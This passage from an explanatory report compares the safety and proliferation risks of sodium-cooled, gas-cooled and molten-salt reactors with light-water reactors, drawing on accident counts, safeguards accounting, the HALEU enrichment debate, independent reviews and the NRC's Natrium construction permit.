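On this evidence, moving fuel in sodium has not been more dangerous to the public than moving it in water, but the sodium accidents were not a severe test. FBTR had started only 19 months before its accident, and its steam generator did not enter service until 1993, so the bent assembly probably contained few fission products. The machine that fell at Monju was not carrying fuel. None of these cases shows what would happen if a hot, heavily used assembly got stuck halfway out of the sodium and lost its cooling.

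Most SFR refuelling has been uneventful. Sauvage describes the handling record at Phénix as good, although refuelling took longer as the equipment aged and the procedures for tracking assemblies became more demanding. He recommends simpler handling movements for future reactors.

At Superphénix, the French engineers counted about 100 reportable events of all kinds over 13 years, only four of which directly involved the fuel. The total works out to 7.8 events a year, compared with about 8 at a French PWR. These counts treat a minor procedural error the same as the cracked drum, which kept the reactor shut for 23 months and lengthened every later refuelling, so the similar rates don't show that the plant was as trouble-free as a PWR.

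## Plutonium, enriched uranium and the spread of nuclear weapons

The way a reactor moves its fuel also affects how easily weapons inspectors can track it. They can count a light-water reactor's fuel assemblies one by one, but a pebble-bed reactor circulates hundreds of thousands of identical fuel balls, and a molten-salt reactor has no separate pieces of fuel to count. Some of these reactors also need more highly enriched uranium, or plutonium separated from used fuel. Designs that depend on this separation carry the greatest weapons risk. For designs that use their fuel once and then store it, the added risk is smaller and arises mostly at the plants that enrich the uranium and make the fuel.

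Sometimes the same feature makes a reactor safer in an accident but increases the risk of weapons proliferation. A small core sheds its decay heat easily, but it also loses more neutrons through its sides, so it generally needs more highly enriched fuel. The metal fuel that helped EBR-II shut itself down also suits a compact form of reprocessing. Lyman, like Pistner and colleagues, therefore judges weapons risk separately from accident safety.

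### How inspectors keep track of fuel

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check that their civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. These checks, called safeguards, aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material soon enough for other countries to respond, according to the National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023). As a benchmark for inspections, the IAEA sets this quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

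At an LWR, inspectors mostly count fuel assemblies, each of which has a serial number. They check the numbers, seal the closed reactor and watch the storage pool with cameras. If an assembly disappears, they can tell from the count, without measuring its contents. At 4.5 per cent enrichment, one significant quantity is spread through 1.67 tonnes of uranium, which would fill three or four PWR assemblies, each about four metres long.

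Counting doesn't work at a plant that handles powders or liquids. There, inspectors draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of plutonium measured at a plant never exactly matches the amount in its records, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the equipment. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are wrong by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so a real loss could go unnoticed. Lyman reports that the IAEA has failed to meet its accounting goals at some plants of this kind.

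### Breeders and separated plutonium

All uranium-fuelled reactors make some plutonium, because uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239 after it absorbs a neutron. An LWR makes roughly six new fissile atoms for every ten it consumes. A fast reactor has more neutrons to spare, and its designers can surround the core with a blanket of uranium-238 to absorb the ones that escape. A reactor that makes more fissile atoms than it consumes is called a breeder. When governments expected uranium to run short, breeding was a much stronger reason than safety to build sodium-cooled reactors.

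The plutonium in a blanket contains a higher share of plutonium-239 than the plutonium in used LWR fuel, which makes it better suited to weapons. Designers can leave the blanket out, but breeding fuel requires reprocessing, which means chemically separating the plutonium for use in new fuel. The standard method, PUREX, dissolves the used fuel in acid and produces pure plutonium. Used fuel is so radioactive that it is dangerous to steal or handle, and reprocessing removes this protection. The National Academies concluded that reprocessing carries greater risks of proliferation and terrorism than using uranium fuel once and disposing of it.

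India used a plan for breeders to justify separating plutonium long before it had a breeder. In the 1950s Homi Bhabha, the founder of its nuclear programme, proposed building reactors that ran on natural uranium, separating their plutonium, and using it to start a fleet of breeders. This gave India a civilian reason to open a reprocessing plant at Trombay in the 1960s. The plant recovered plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and India used some of it in its nuclear test of May 1974. According to Lyman, the United States had supplied the reprocessing technology, also on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. India's first breeder, the FBTR, did not start until 1985.

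The plutonium came from neither a breeder nor an LWR. The case shows that a country planning breeders has a respectable reason to stockpile plutonium many years before it needs any. It doesn't prove that breeders cause proliferation, since a government determined to build a bomb might have found another excuse for the plant.

In response to the test, Presidents Ford and Carter stopped commercial reprocessing in the United States, hoping other countries would follow. Lyman says American opposition was largely responsible for halting reprocessing programmes in Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but American companies found reprocessing too expensive.

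Japan received American consent to reprocess and by 2018 owned about 46 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than 5,700 significant quantities. It had originally wanted the plutonium largely for breeders such as Monju, which hardly ran. Japan has not made weapons from it, and most of the stock is in Britain and France, but the country still took on the security burden of a breeder programme.

### Pyroprocessing

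Pyroprocessing separates used metal fuel with an electric current in molten salt, without acid or water. The plutonium comes out mixed with uranium and other heavy elements, which is why supporters say the process resists proliferation. The Science Council for Global Initiatives, which promotes fast reactors, says pyroprocessing could close the fuel cycle "while increasing proliferation resistance". The US Department of Energy used to make a similar argument.

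Bari, Cheng and colleagues (2009), in *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing*, tested the claim against PUREX. Most of the team came from American national laboratories, including Argonne, where engineers had developed pyroprocessing. They imagined a plant in a country without nuclear weapons, under full IAEA inspection. They asked how hard it would be for the government to divert plutonium secretly or to leave the treaty and take it openly, and how hard it would be for an outside group to steal it.

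Pyroprocessing was in the lowest-risk group of methods, but it offered "only a modest improvement" over PUREX, mainly against theft by outsiders. A government skilled enough to run such a plant could also finish the separation. The team estimated that one that had prepared in advance could convert the plant within a few days to a few weeks of leaving the treaty. The IAEA and the UN Security Council might need at least that long to agree on a response. The extra radiation from the mixed product would also be unlikely to stop thieves who were willing to be injured.

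These findings also went into the Department of Energy's 2008 draft assessment. Lyman summarises that draft as concluding that pyroprocessing would be no less risky than PUREX, which is slightly stronger than Bari and colleagues' finding. He argues that it would be worse, because inspectors would have more trouble measuring the plutonium. A PUREX plant dissolves each batch of fuel in a tank from which inspectors can take a representative sample. A pyroprocessing plant has no equivalent, so its operators would have to calculate how much plutonium was in the fuel, typically with an error of around 10 per cent, or 100 kilograms per tonne of plutonium.

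A later study for the department modelled a pyroprocessing plant designed with inspection in mind. With realistic measurement errors, the chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within 30 days was between 13 and 63 per cent, depending on the scenario, against a target of 95 per cent. Better instruments might improve this, but Lyman found none close to ready.

Advocates of recycling still expect to solve its proliferation problem. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (April 2026) argued that the United States can now deal with this risk, along with the cost and waste of recycling, and praised pyroprocessing as simpler and more modular than PUREX. Building a small, modular plant beside each reactor would avoid moving plutonium by road. Lyman accepts this benefit but thinks the larger number of sensitive sites would outweigh it. He is probably right about countries without nuclear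 weapons, since each site would need its own inspectors.

If a country already runs a PUREX plant, switching to pyroprocessing might make theft a little harder. But most countries with reactors simply store their used fuel, and the Arms Control Association calls storage "far more proliferation-resistant" than any form of reprocessing. A fast reactor that requires a country to start reprocessing would therefore increase the risk, whichever method it chose.

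### The dispute over HALEU

Many of the new reactors avoid reprocessing, at least at first, by using high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). LWR fuel is enriched to less than 5 per cent uranium-235. The Xe-100 would use 15.5 per cent, and many other designs would use 19.75 per cent, just under the level at which regulators treat uranium as weapons-usable.

This 20 per cent limit dates from 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) recounts that the official who proposed it also wanted to cap how much uranium enriched above 10 per cent any one country could hold. The government later dropped the cap but kept the 20 per cent limit. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union ignored that limit too and exported weapons-grade fuel to about forty countries. The limit returned for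 new reactors after India's nuclear test.

Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) reopened the question in *Science*, arguing that some uranium enriched to well below 20 per cent can be used in weapons. This had mattered little, they said, only because research reactors held so little of it, whereas a single power reactor might contain several tonnes. They wanted experts from the weapons laboratories to review the risk and an independent body to check the result. In the meantime, they favoured limiting power-reactor fuel to between 10 and 12 per cent enrichment. Otherwise, they said, owners should protect large quantities of HALEU as strictly as plutonium, with security designed to prevent theft and not just detect it early.

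The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents nuclear professionals, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It objected to the United States changing an international limit on its own, and complained that the Science paper had prejudged the review. It also called the paper's warning that some countries could be "only days away from a bomb" inflammatory and unsupported.

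The society was right about the last two points. The paper gives no analysis to support "days", and it names a lower limit as a key outcome of a review that had not yet begun. But the 60-year record is weak evidence about power reactors. Lyman estimated that the United States supplied foreign research reactors with about 1.5 tonnes of HALEU a year, while the industry projected that American demand would be more than 200 tonnes a year by 2031. The inspections worked for small amounts at a few sites, and nobody has tried them on a trade a hundred times larger.

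Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the Science paper's case unconvincing and argued that any limit should weigh the risks of higher enrichment against its benefits. They expected a lower limit to set back reactor technology significantly, whereas Kemp and colleagues thought many designs could adapt at modest expense. A classified review could settle how usable HALEU is in weapons, but not how much reactor performance is worth giving up. Published reviews by the national laboratories have called HALEU "impractical, but not impossible" for a group outside government to use directly.

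HALEU also gives a head start to a country that wants to enrich uranium further. Lyman calculates that reaching weapons grade from 19.75 per cent takes about a third as much enrichment work as from 5 per cent. He adds that this matters little for a country with large commercial enrichment plants but more for one with little capacity, such as Iran, which agreed in 2013 to reduce its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent.

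International rules on enriched uranium are inconsistent. The IAEA's security guidance calls for stronger protection of uranium enriched to 10 per cent and above, but its safeguards use the same 75-kilogram threshold and one-year detection goal for all uranium below 20 per cent. Lyman suggests a lower threshold and a shorter detection goal for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), but doubts that the IAEA's governing board would approve them. In a separate paper, *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Lyman (2025) proposed moving large quantities of HALEU into the strictest security category. Current rules never place it there, however much a site holds.

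In January 2025 Jill Hruby, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, responded to both sides. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) said the agency was completing plans to commission a report from the National Academies. No public findings seem to have followed. The government has continued to promote the fuel. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes how the agency dilutes surplus weapons uranium to make HALEU for industry and helps companies to design safeguards into their reactors. Designing safeguards in early is sensible, but the agency assessing the risk is also supplying the fuel. Kemp and colleagues had asked for an independent check because they saw a similar conflict of interest at NNSA's parent department.

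For now, the scarcity of HALEU limits the risk. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, warns that supply may not meet demand in the near term. A stricter enrichment limit would be much cheaper to introduce before companies have built reactors and fuel plants for uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent.

### Counting pebbles

The fuel balls in a pebble-bed reactor have no serial numbers, and inspectors can't seal the vessel between refuellings because the balls go in and out while the reactor runs. Inspectors instead rely on counters, cameras and radiation detectors on the pipes, and must check both that no material goes missing and that nothing undeclared goes in. The National Academies concluded that accounting for material is harder in pebble-bed and molten-salt reactors than in reactors with stationary solid fuel.

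But each ball contains so little uranium that the count doesn't need to be perfect. The 12,000 kernels in an HTR-PM ball, each half a millimetre across, add up to about 7 grams of uranium. If a ball for the Xe-100 holds the same amount, enriched to 15.5 per cent, it contains about 1.1 grams of uranium-235. One significant quantity would then take nearly 70,000 fresh balls. They would weigh around 14 tonnes and contain about a third of the 1.5 tonnes of uranium that Lyman gives for the reactor's first core. Miscounting by 1,000 balls would mean an error of less than 2 per cent of a significant quantity.

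Diverting that many balls would be slow and conspicuous, and the thief would still have to separate the uranium from its graphite and coatings. Used balls are also unattractive because each contains well under a gram of plutonium, mixed with radioactive fission products. By this measure, a pebble-bed reactor may be a less attractive target than an LWR, where a few assemblies would be enough, though assemblies are far easier to count than balls.

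This protection begins only after the factory has sealed the uranium, which it first handles in bulk, into balls. Lyman compared two fuel plants, each supplying reactors that total 60,000 MW (electric). The LWR plant would process about 720 significant quantities a year and the Xe-100 plant about 740, so the loss of one would be about equally hard to notice at either plant. The loss would be more serious at the Xe-100 plant because its uranium is closer to weapons grade.

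### Liquid fuel and uranium-233

Molten-salt fuel has no separate pieces for inspectors to count, so they would need to measure it in bulk while it was hot, intensely radioactive and changing in composition. Part of it would be in pumps, pipes and heat exchangers. If the plant also processed its salt on site, inspectors would have to track the fuel through that equipment too.

The uranium that escaped from the MSRE's stored salt shows how hard such fuel can be to track. Most of it was uranium-233, for which the IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kilograms, and about twice that amount moved unnoticed. The owners were not running the kind of accounting system that inspectors would require today, but they had no reason to hide anything, and their records of where the material was were still wrong.

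Thorium forms uranium-233 when it absorbs neutrons, much as uranium-238 forms plutonium. Lyman classes uranium-233 with plutonium as highly attractive for use in weapons. Some advocates say thorium fuel resists proliferation, partly because uranium-233 usually contains a little uranium-232, whose decay products emit penetrating radiation. This radiation makes the material harder to handle and easier to detect, but it does not rule out use in weapons. According to the National Academies, safeguards developed for uranium and plutonium do not carry over to thorium fuel, and the many variants of the thorium cycle will need new technology.

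Molten-salt reactors don't have to use thorium. Terrestrial Energy plans to fuel its reactor with uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, as in LWRs, and has no plans to reprocess the salt on site. Such a reactor avoids HALEU and uranium-233, though inspectors would still have to measure the liquid fuel.

### The light-water reactor's share of the risk

LWRs also need enriched uranium, and a plant that makes their fuel can make weapons-grade uranium too. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer working for a contractor to a European company set up to enrich uranium for power reactors, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. American pressure helped to halt Pakistan's purchase of a reprocessing plant, but the country used centrifuges to produce highly enriched uranium for its weapons. Pakistan's case is at least as strong an argument against the LWR's fuel cycle as India's test is against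 the breeder's.

A large LWR also discharges roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year in its used fuel, or about 25 significant quantities. The plutonium is hard to extract without a reprocessing plant, but the radiation that protects it fades over the following decades. Most of the world's civilian reprocessing has used LWR fuel, so this risk isn't confined to breeders.

| Reactor and fuel cycle | Reprocessing | Main added difficulty compared with an LWR that uses its fuel once |
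|---|---|---|
| Pebble-bed reactor | No | More highly enriched uranium; moving balls |
| SFR that uses HALEU once | No | More highly enriched uranium |
| SFR that breeds its own fuel | Yes | Separated plutonium |
| MSR that uses uranium once | No | Fuel that inspectors can't count |
| MSR that breeds uranium-233 | Yes, often on site | Weapons-usable uranium in a liquid |

Reactors that need less enrichment than an LWR could reduce the risk that comes from enrichment. TerraPower estimated that one of its earlier fast-reactor concepts, which would breed plutonium and burn it in place without reprocessing, would need only a quarter as much enrichment per unit of electricity as an LWR. Nobody has built such a reactor. The Xe-100 would need about a quarter more enrichment than an LWR, by Lyman's figures, and a very small fast reactor proposed by Oklo would need more than 25 times as much as an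 LWR. A breeder could eventually run without enrichment, but its owner would need a reprocessing plant.

Bari and colleagues recommended confining reprocessing to a few states with strong non-proliferation records. Enrichment already works roughly like this, since most countries with LWRs buy their fuel from a small number of suppliers. They could buy HALEU the same way, without owning an enrichment plant. The arrangement would not work for a breeder with its own reprocessing plant, because a country that bought the reactor would get the sensitive equipment with it.

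## Accident counts, calculated risks and the verdicts of reviewers

Sodium-cooled fast reactors have melted fuel about twenty times as often per year of operation as commercial light-water reactors (LWRs). That comparison rests on just two accidents in early reactors and excludes weapons risk. High-temperature gas-cooled reactors (HTGRs) have never had a core melt, but they have run for too few years for that to prove much. Calculated risks are lowest for the newest LWRs, though nobody can check those figures against experience. Reviewers who compared whole designs mostly could not show that the alternatives were safer, with the possible exception of small HTGRs.

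### Counting melted cores

By about 2008, eighteen sodium-cooled fast reactors had run for a total of 388 reactor-years. Fuel had melted in two of them, EBR-I and Fermi 1, a rate of one accident every 194 reactor-years. This assumes that the eighteen include EBR-I, which was cooled by a sodium-potassium alloy rather than pure sodium.

Power reactors of all types have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and LWRs probably account for about 15,000 of those. Four commercial LWR cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima. This count excludes Chernobyl, whose reactor was neither an LWR nor a passively safe design. The rate for LWRs is therefore about one meltdown per 3,750 reactor-years.

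Luck plays a large part in numbers this small. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate λ, the chance of exactly n accidents in T reactor-years is

P(n) = (λT)^n × e^(−λT) / n!

For two accidents, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 expected accidents, where the chance of two or more is 2.5 per cent, to 7.2, where the chance of two or fewer is 2.5 per cent. Dividing by 388 gives a rate of 0.06 to 1.9 per cent a year.

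If a type of reactor has λ accidents per reactor-year on average, the chance that it runs for T reactor-years without one is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3, so the highest plausible rate for a type with no accidents is about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. High-temperature gas-cooled reactors have run for perhaps 100 reactor-years without a core melt, so their rate of core melts is probably below 3 per cent per reactor-year.

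| Type | Reactor-years | Reactors with melted fuel | Rate per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial LWRs | About 15,000 | 4 | 0.027% | 0.007 to 0.07% |
| SFRs, to about 2008 | 388 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.06 to 1.9% |
| HTGRs | About 100 | 0 | Unknown | Below 3% |

The ranges for LWRs and SFRs barely overlap. If the two types melted fuel at the same rate, the chance of two or more of the six cases occurring in SFRs would be only about 1 per cent. On its face, this is fairly strong evidence that SFRs melted fuel more often.

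The HTGR record is consistent with a reactor far safer than the LWR, but also with one a hundred times worse. HTGRs would have to run for about 11,000 reactor-years without an accident before counting alone could show that they melt fuel less often than LWRs have. A fleet of 500 modules would take 22 years to do that, so the case for the HTGR has to rest on physics and tests.

Counting is useless for molten-salt reactors, which have run for very little time and whose fuel is already liquid.

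### Why the count is weak evidence

The result depends heavily on EBR-I, a tiny experimental reactor whose operators were deliberately investigating its instability when the core melted. Without it, the SFRs had one accident in about 376 reactor-years. If both types were equally prone to accidents, the chance that at least one of five would occur in an SFR is about 12 per cent, which few people would regard as convincing evidence of a difference.

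Leaving out EBR-I is reasonable because the LWR count also leaves out experimental and military reactors. One of these was SL-1, a small boiling-water reactor that the US Army ran in Idaho. In January 1961, during maintenance, an operator lifted the central control rod much too far by hand. The power multiplied within milliseconds and destroyed the core, and all three men on duty died. No runaway chain reaction at a sodium-cooled fast reactor has killed anyone. A fair comparison of early reactors would have to include both SL-1 and the Sodium Reactor Experiment, which was sodium-cooled but not a fast reactor.

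Both SFR accidents happened before the end of 1966. The eighteen reactors then ran for roughly 350 more reactor-years without melting any fuel, which puts the later rate below about 0.9 per cent a year. This record is encouraging, but even if SFRs were still ten times as likely as LWRs to melt fuel, we would expect only about one accident in that time, so seeing none would be unsurprising.

Comparing prototypes with a mature industry is also unfair. Lyman notes that American operators and researchers took three decades to raise the average output of LWRs from 50 to 90 per cent of their potential. Over that time they also learned which components fail and how operators misread their instruments. Most SFRs were one of a kind, so their operators had to repeat much of this learning. But a new SFR design built by a company that has never operated a reactor is also closer to a prototype than to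 a mature plant, so the prototypes' record may be the better guide to its first years.

The count also gives very different accidents equal weight. Only two of Fermi 1's fuel assemblies melted, and the plant later returned to full power with a new core, according to *U.S. SFR Experimental and Operational Experience* (2010). At Fukushima, three large cores melted and contaminated the surrounding region. If we count only accidents with a large release of radioactive material, LWRs have had one, involving three reactors, and SFRs have had none. But the SFRs' lack of large releases is weak evidence too, because it covers only 388 reactor-years.

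Fukushima also violates the assumption that accidents are independent, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors. Counting it as one accident halves the LWR rate. A safety metric based on melted fuel leaves out the contamination at the AVR.

### Calculated core damage frequencies

Since accidents are rare, engineers estimate their frequency from the failures that would have to occur together. The core damage frequency (CDF) is

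CDF = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of fault i, such as a loss of outside power or a broken pipe, and pᵢ is the chance that the plant's defences then fail to protect the fuel. Engineers calculate pᵢ by tracing what each pump, valve and operator would have to do and multiplying the chances that they fail.

In 1975, the first large study of this kind estimated the core damage frequency of American LWRs at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If that rate applied to all LWRs, we would expect 0.75 melted cores in 15,000 reactor-years. Four cores have melted, but in only two accidents, and the chance of two or more accidents at that rate is about 17 per cent. The estimate may have been too low, but two accidents are not enough to show that it was.

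The calculated core-damage frequencies published for the newest LWRs are far lower. Westinghouse's AP1000, a pressurised-water reactor with passive cooling, has a frequency of about 5 in 10 million per reactor-year. GE Hitachi's ESBWR, an unbuilt boiling-water reactor, has a frequency of about 2 in 100 million per reactor-year for faults that begin inside the plant while it is running. Taken literally, the AP1000 figure makes it a hundred times less likely than the LWRs of 1975 to suffer core damage.

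Nobody will ever confirm this by counting accidents, because by the rule of three that would take 6 million reactor-years without one. Calculated risks are useful for finding a plant's weak points and for comparing two versions of one design, but much less useful for comparing different types of reactor, especially if only one set of figures includes earthquakes and floods.

A small change in assumptions can also change the calculated risk a thousandfold. Suppose a plant loses its coolant pumps once every ten years and has two shutdown systems, each of which fails once in 10,000 attempts. If these failures are independent, both systems fail together once in 100 million attempts, so the pumps and both systems fail together once in a billion years. But if one in ten of the failures disables both systems, perhaps because of a shared manufacturing fault, the same accident happens once in a million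 years, even though each system on its own is as reliable as before.

A difference of this kind would have legal consequences for Natrium, because the licensing method sets a dose limit for an accident expected once in a million years but not for one expected once in a billion years. LWR operators have decades of records showing how often similar components fail together. Natrium's designers have some evidence from earlier SFRs but none from a plant like their own.

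Passive cooling is hard to put into such a calculation because it can fail without any component breaking. Natural circulation depends on small differences in temperature and density, so it may be weaker than predicted. In Natrium, heat must also cross a gap between the reactor vessel and a second vessel around it before air can carry it away. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wants TerraPower to validate its models of both processes. The committee found that some of Natrium's safety calculations were much more complex than those for other reactor types, and that the preliminary safety report did not discuss their uncertainties or margins. One missing margin was how close the fuel and cladding would come to forming the eutectic that worried the EBR-II engineers.

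Few comparable figures exist for the other alternatives. Weinberg and colleagues reported one in 1984, but it was for a large HTGR, which differs greatly from a modern modular one. Lyman used mainly qualitative judgements in his survey because no safety studies of the alternatives were as accurate and rigorous as those for LWRs.

Core damage is also a poor measure for some of these reactors. HTGR fuel leaks gradually as it gets hotter, so there is no obvious temperature at which the core counts as damaged. For Natrium and the Xe-100, the applicants instead calculated how often each accident would happen and how large a radiation dose it would cause. This is a more sensible measure because it reflects harm to people, but it requires engineers to make another uncertain estimate, of how much radioactive material would escape.

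### Light-water reactors with passive cooling

The AP1000 shows that a water-cooled reactor can rely largely on passive cooling. If all other power fails, battery-powered controls open valves, and hot water from the reactor circulates by convection through a heat exchanger in a large tank inside the containment. If a pipe breaks, water also drains from tanks into the reactor under gravity. The water in the large tank eventually boils, and the steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment and runs back down. Outside, air rises past the steel by convection while water from a roof tank wets the surface and evaporates.

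The water in the roof tank lasts about three days, after which someone has to refill it. By the decay-heat formula, a 3,400 MW (thermal) reactor still produces about 11 MW of heat at that point, enough to evaporate around 5 kilograms of water a second. An ordinary fire pump can refill the tank because the water only has to reach the outside of the building, whereas at Fukushima it had to be pumped into a pressurised vessel.

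The AP1000 keeps the large output of a conventional plant, which a small HTGR cannot, but it still needs valves to open at the start and water after three days. An HTGR module that loses its pumps needs neither to protect its fuel. In that accident, the HTGR still has an advantage over the AP1000, though a much smaller one than over the LWRs of the 1970s. The AP1000, however, has a pressure-tight containment in case the cooling fails.

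Passive LWRs are also more developed than most rival designs. Lyman points out that the first AP1000 produced power in 2018, at Sanmen in China, after more than 30 years of research, development and construction. He also notes that cost overruns ended one American AP1000 project and doubled the cost of another. The designers had hoped passive cooling would make the plant cheap to build, but it did not.

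The newest American example is the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority plans to build at Clinch River. It circulates water through the core without pumps, even in normal operation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards finished its review in June 2026. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation*, the NRC staff found reasonable assurance that the final design would have an adequate safety margin.

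Lyman concludes that LWRs can adopt nearly all the improvements that developers of other reactors advertise, including passive cooling, modular construction and underground siting. He is right about passive cooling. But no LWR can match the low power density of a small HTGR or operate at the low pressure of an SFR, and the best safety arguments for the alternatives depend on these features.

### Three independent reviews

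In 2015, at the request of France's nuclear safety authority, IRSN assessed the reactor types that the Generation IV International Forum, an international research programme, had selected in the early 2000s. Most of these plants did not exist, so IRSN judged the "safety potential" of each type from its materials, physics and likely design. It looked in particular for "tolerant" designs, which react mildly when something goes wrong inside or outside the plant.

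IRSN's standard of comparison was a Generation III reactor, specifically the EPR, a large modern PWR then under construction at Flamanville. This is a much harder standard to beat than the plants at Three Mile Island or Fukushima. The *Review of Generation IV Nuclear Energy Systems* reached these verdicts:

| Type | Main safety strength | Main safety weakness | Much safer than Generation III? |
|---|---|---|---|
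| Sodium-cooled fast | Low pressure, wide margin to boiling | Sodium reacts with air, water and some fuels | Could be at least as safe; more than that unknown |
| Very-high-temperature gas-cooled | Survives loss of cooling without active systems | Materials may not withstand the heat; must stay small | Perhaps |
| Lead-cooled fast | Coolant doesn't burn or boil easily | Lead corrodes steel and can freeze | Unknown |
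| Gas-cooled fast | None that would bring a large gain | Needs active cooling soon after a fault | Not as then designed |
| Molten-salt | Chain reaction should be very stable | Depends on draining the salt | Not shown |
| Supercritical-water | None compared with other water reactors | Heats up quickly once shut down | Unknown |

IRSN concluded overall that it lacked the data to say whether any of these types would be significantly safer than a Generation III reactor, except perhaps the high-temperature reactor. Often this meant that too little was known, not that the reactors would be no safer. IRSN said there were few studies of how they would behave in a severe accident, and it advised readers to treat its comparisons with caution.

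Its one exception also reflects the designers' priorities. IRSN thought the HTGRs of the 1980s already had the safety advantage, and that the very-high-temperature version, which would heat its helium to about 1,000°C for efficiency and industrial uses, added nothing to it. IRSN also warned that the main goals of fast reactors, saving uranium and dealing with waste, were not necessarily compatible with a large gain in safety, because pursuing them tends to require high temperatures and toxic or corrosive coolants.

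Lyman's verdict, in a 2021 survey for the Union of Concerned Scientists, was harsher. He reviewed hundreds of documents and rated each type against current LWRs on safety, sustainability, and the risk of weapons proliferation and terrorism. He rated SFRs and MSRs as less safe than LWRs. He rated HTGRs "not enough information" because he thought faulty fuel, leaks of air or water, and the lack of a strong containment might cancel out their advantages. He concluded that almost none of the designs offered enough improvement to justify their risks.

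Lyman and IRSN therefore agree that HTGRs are the hardest of the three families to dismiss. They disagree most about SFRs. IRSN thought an SFR could be at least as safe as an EPR, while Lyman warned that a severe accident might make the core explode like a small nuclear bomb. The physics of some fast cores makes such an explosion possible, but that is little evidence of how likely it is. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that Natrium's fuel contains no added plutonium, so boiling sodium would add less reactivity than in many earlier SFRs.

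Lyman's case for prototypes is stronger. He reports that the NRC concluded in the 1990s that it would need results from a representative prototype before licensing either an SFR or an HTGR. In 2017, however, the US Department of Energy judged both types ready for commercial demonstration. IRSN had called the SFR the only one of the six types it reviewed that was mature enough for a *prototype* in the first half of this century. The tests at EBR-II and the HTR-PM address only part of Lyman's objection, because EBR-II was very small and the HTR-PM kept its helium pressure during its tests.

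In the third review, Pistner and colleagues (2024) assessed several reactor lines for Germany's BASE and found none with an overall advantage over existing LWRs. They judged safety, fuel supply, waste and proliferation separately, so a reactor could do better on one criterion without having an overall advantage. Their finding therefore does not contradict the strong results for small HTGRs in a loss of cooling.

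Two of these reviews came from organisations with long records of criticising nuclear power, and the third came from the technical adviser to a regulator more familiar with PWRs than with other designs. None of the reviewers had much to gain from finding that the alternatives were safer. But the companies that sell the alternatives have at least as strong an interest in their designs being judged safer, and they have not published figures that would settle the question.

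### The Natrium permit

The NRC decides whether a particular plant at a particular site would pose an undue risk to the public. It does not rank reactors, so a permit is not evidence that a reactor is safer than an LWR. A permit does show that a regulator with access to unpublished design details found no reason to stop the project.

On 4 March 2026, the NRC's commissioners authorised construction of Natrium at Kemmerer. Power Magazine reports that the vote was unanimous and that this was the first approval in more than 40 years of a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water. In their *Memorandum and Order* (2026), the commissioners found that TerraPower could build and operate the plant at the site without undue risk, and stated that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design".

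These statements are compatible because an applicant for a construction permit needs only a preliminary design. The applicant must describe the main safety features, identify those that need more research, and have a reasonable programme for researching them. The commissioners must find reasonable assurance that the company will settle the open questions before construction is due to end. They sent the staff and the company nine written questions on safety and the environment, and judged whether the staff's review was thorough and its findings well supported, but did not repeat the safety analysis.

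One of the largest uncertainties is Natrium's sodium-salt heat exchanger, a component that no earlier SFR used. The intermediate sodium heats molten salt, which flows to tanks on a separate part of the site and makes steam there. Because the sodium never flows next to water in a steam generator, an accident like the one at PFR is almost impossible. But the sodium might react with the salt if the exchanger leaked. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the exchanger innovative but one of the least mature parts of the plant. TerraPower intends to design it so that the sodium and salt can't react, or to show that only a negligible amount could, and the permit requires the company to report on its research every year.

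Sodium fires are another open question. The commissioners asked whether existing fire standards were sufficient, and both the staff and the company said they were sufficient for a construction permit. The details depend on the final layout of the plant. For the operating licence, the advisory committee wants models of how a sodium fire would develop and more information about the barriers that would limit it. The NRC also mentioned that sodium left on used fuel could react when crews move the fuel from sodium into water.

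The committee paid particular attention to the containment. Natrium is the first SFR to rely on functional containment. Some of its barriers may leak more than those of earlier SFRs, and some outer components would not have to meet the strictest safety standards. The committee thought TerraPower could probably justify this, because Natrium's other improvements should reduce the overall risk. But the committee was comparing Natrium with earlier SFRs, which often had stronger containment and weaker shutdown or cooling systems. It did not say the risk would be lower than at a modern LWR.

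The staff finished its review nine months ahead of schedule, helped by a smaller core team, more audits and shorter documentation. The NRC granted four exemptions from its rules, including one on emergency core cooling, because many of these rules were written for LWRs. According to Power Magazine, the agency is working towards new deadlines of 12 to 18 months for licensing decisions. The speed of the review doesn't necessarily mean it was careless, and the advisory committee independently reached the same conclusion as the staff. But the schedule makes the operating licence more important.

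Before the reactor can run, TerraPower has to submit a final safety analysis that describes the plant as built. The advisory committee expects it to include the completed risk assessment and the uncertainties and margins that are still missing. The NRC then has to find reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public.

### The permit for an HTGR in Texas

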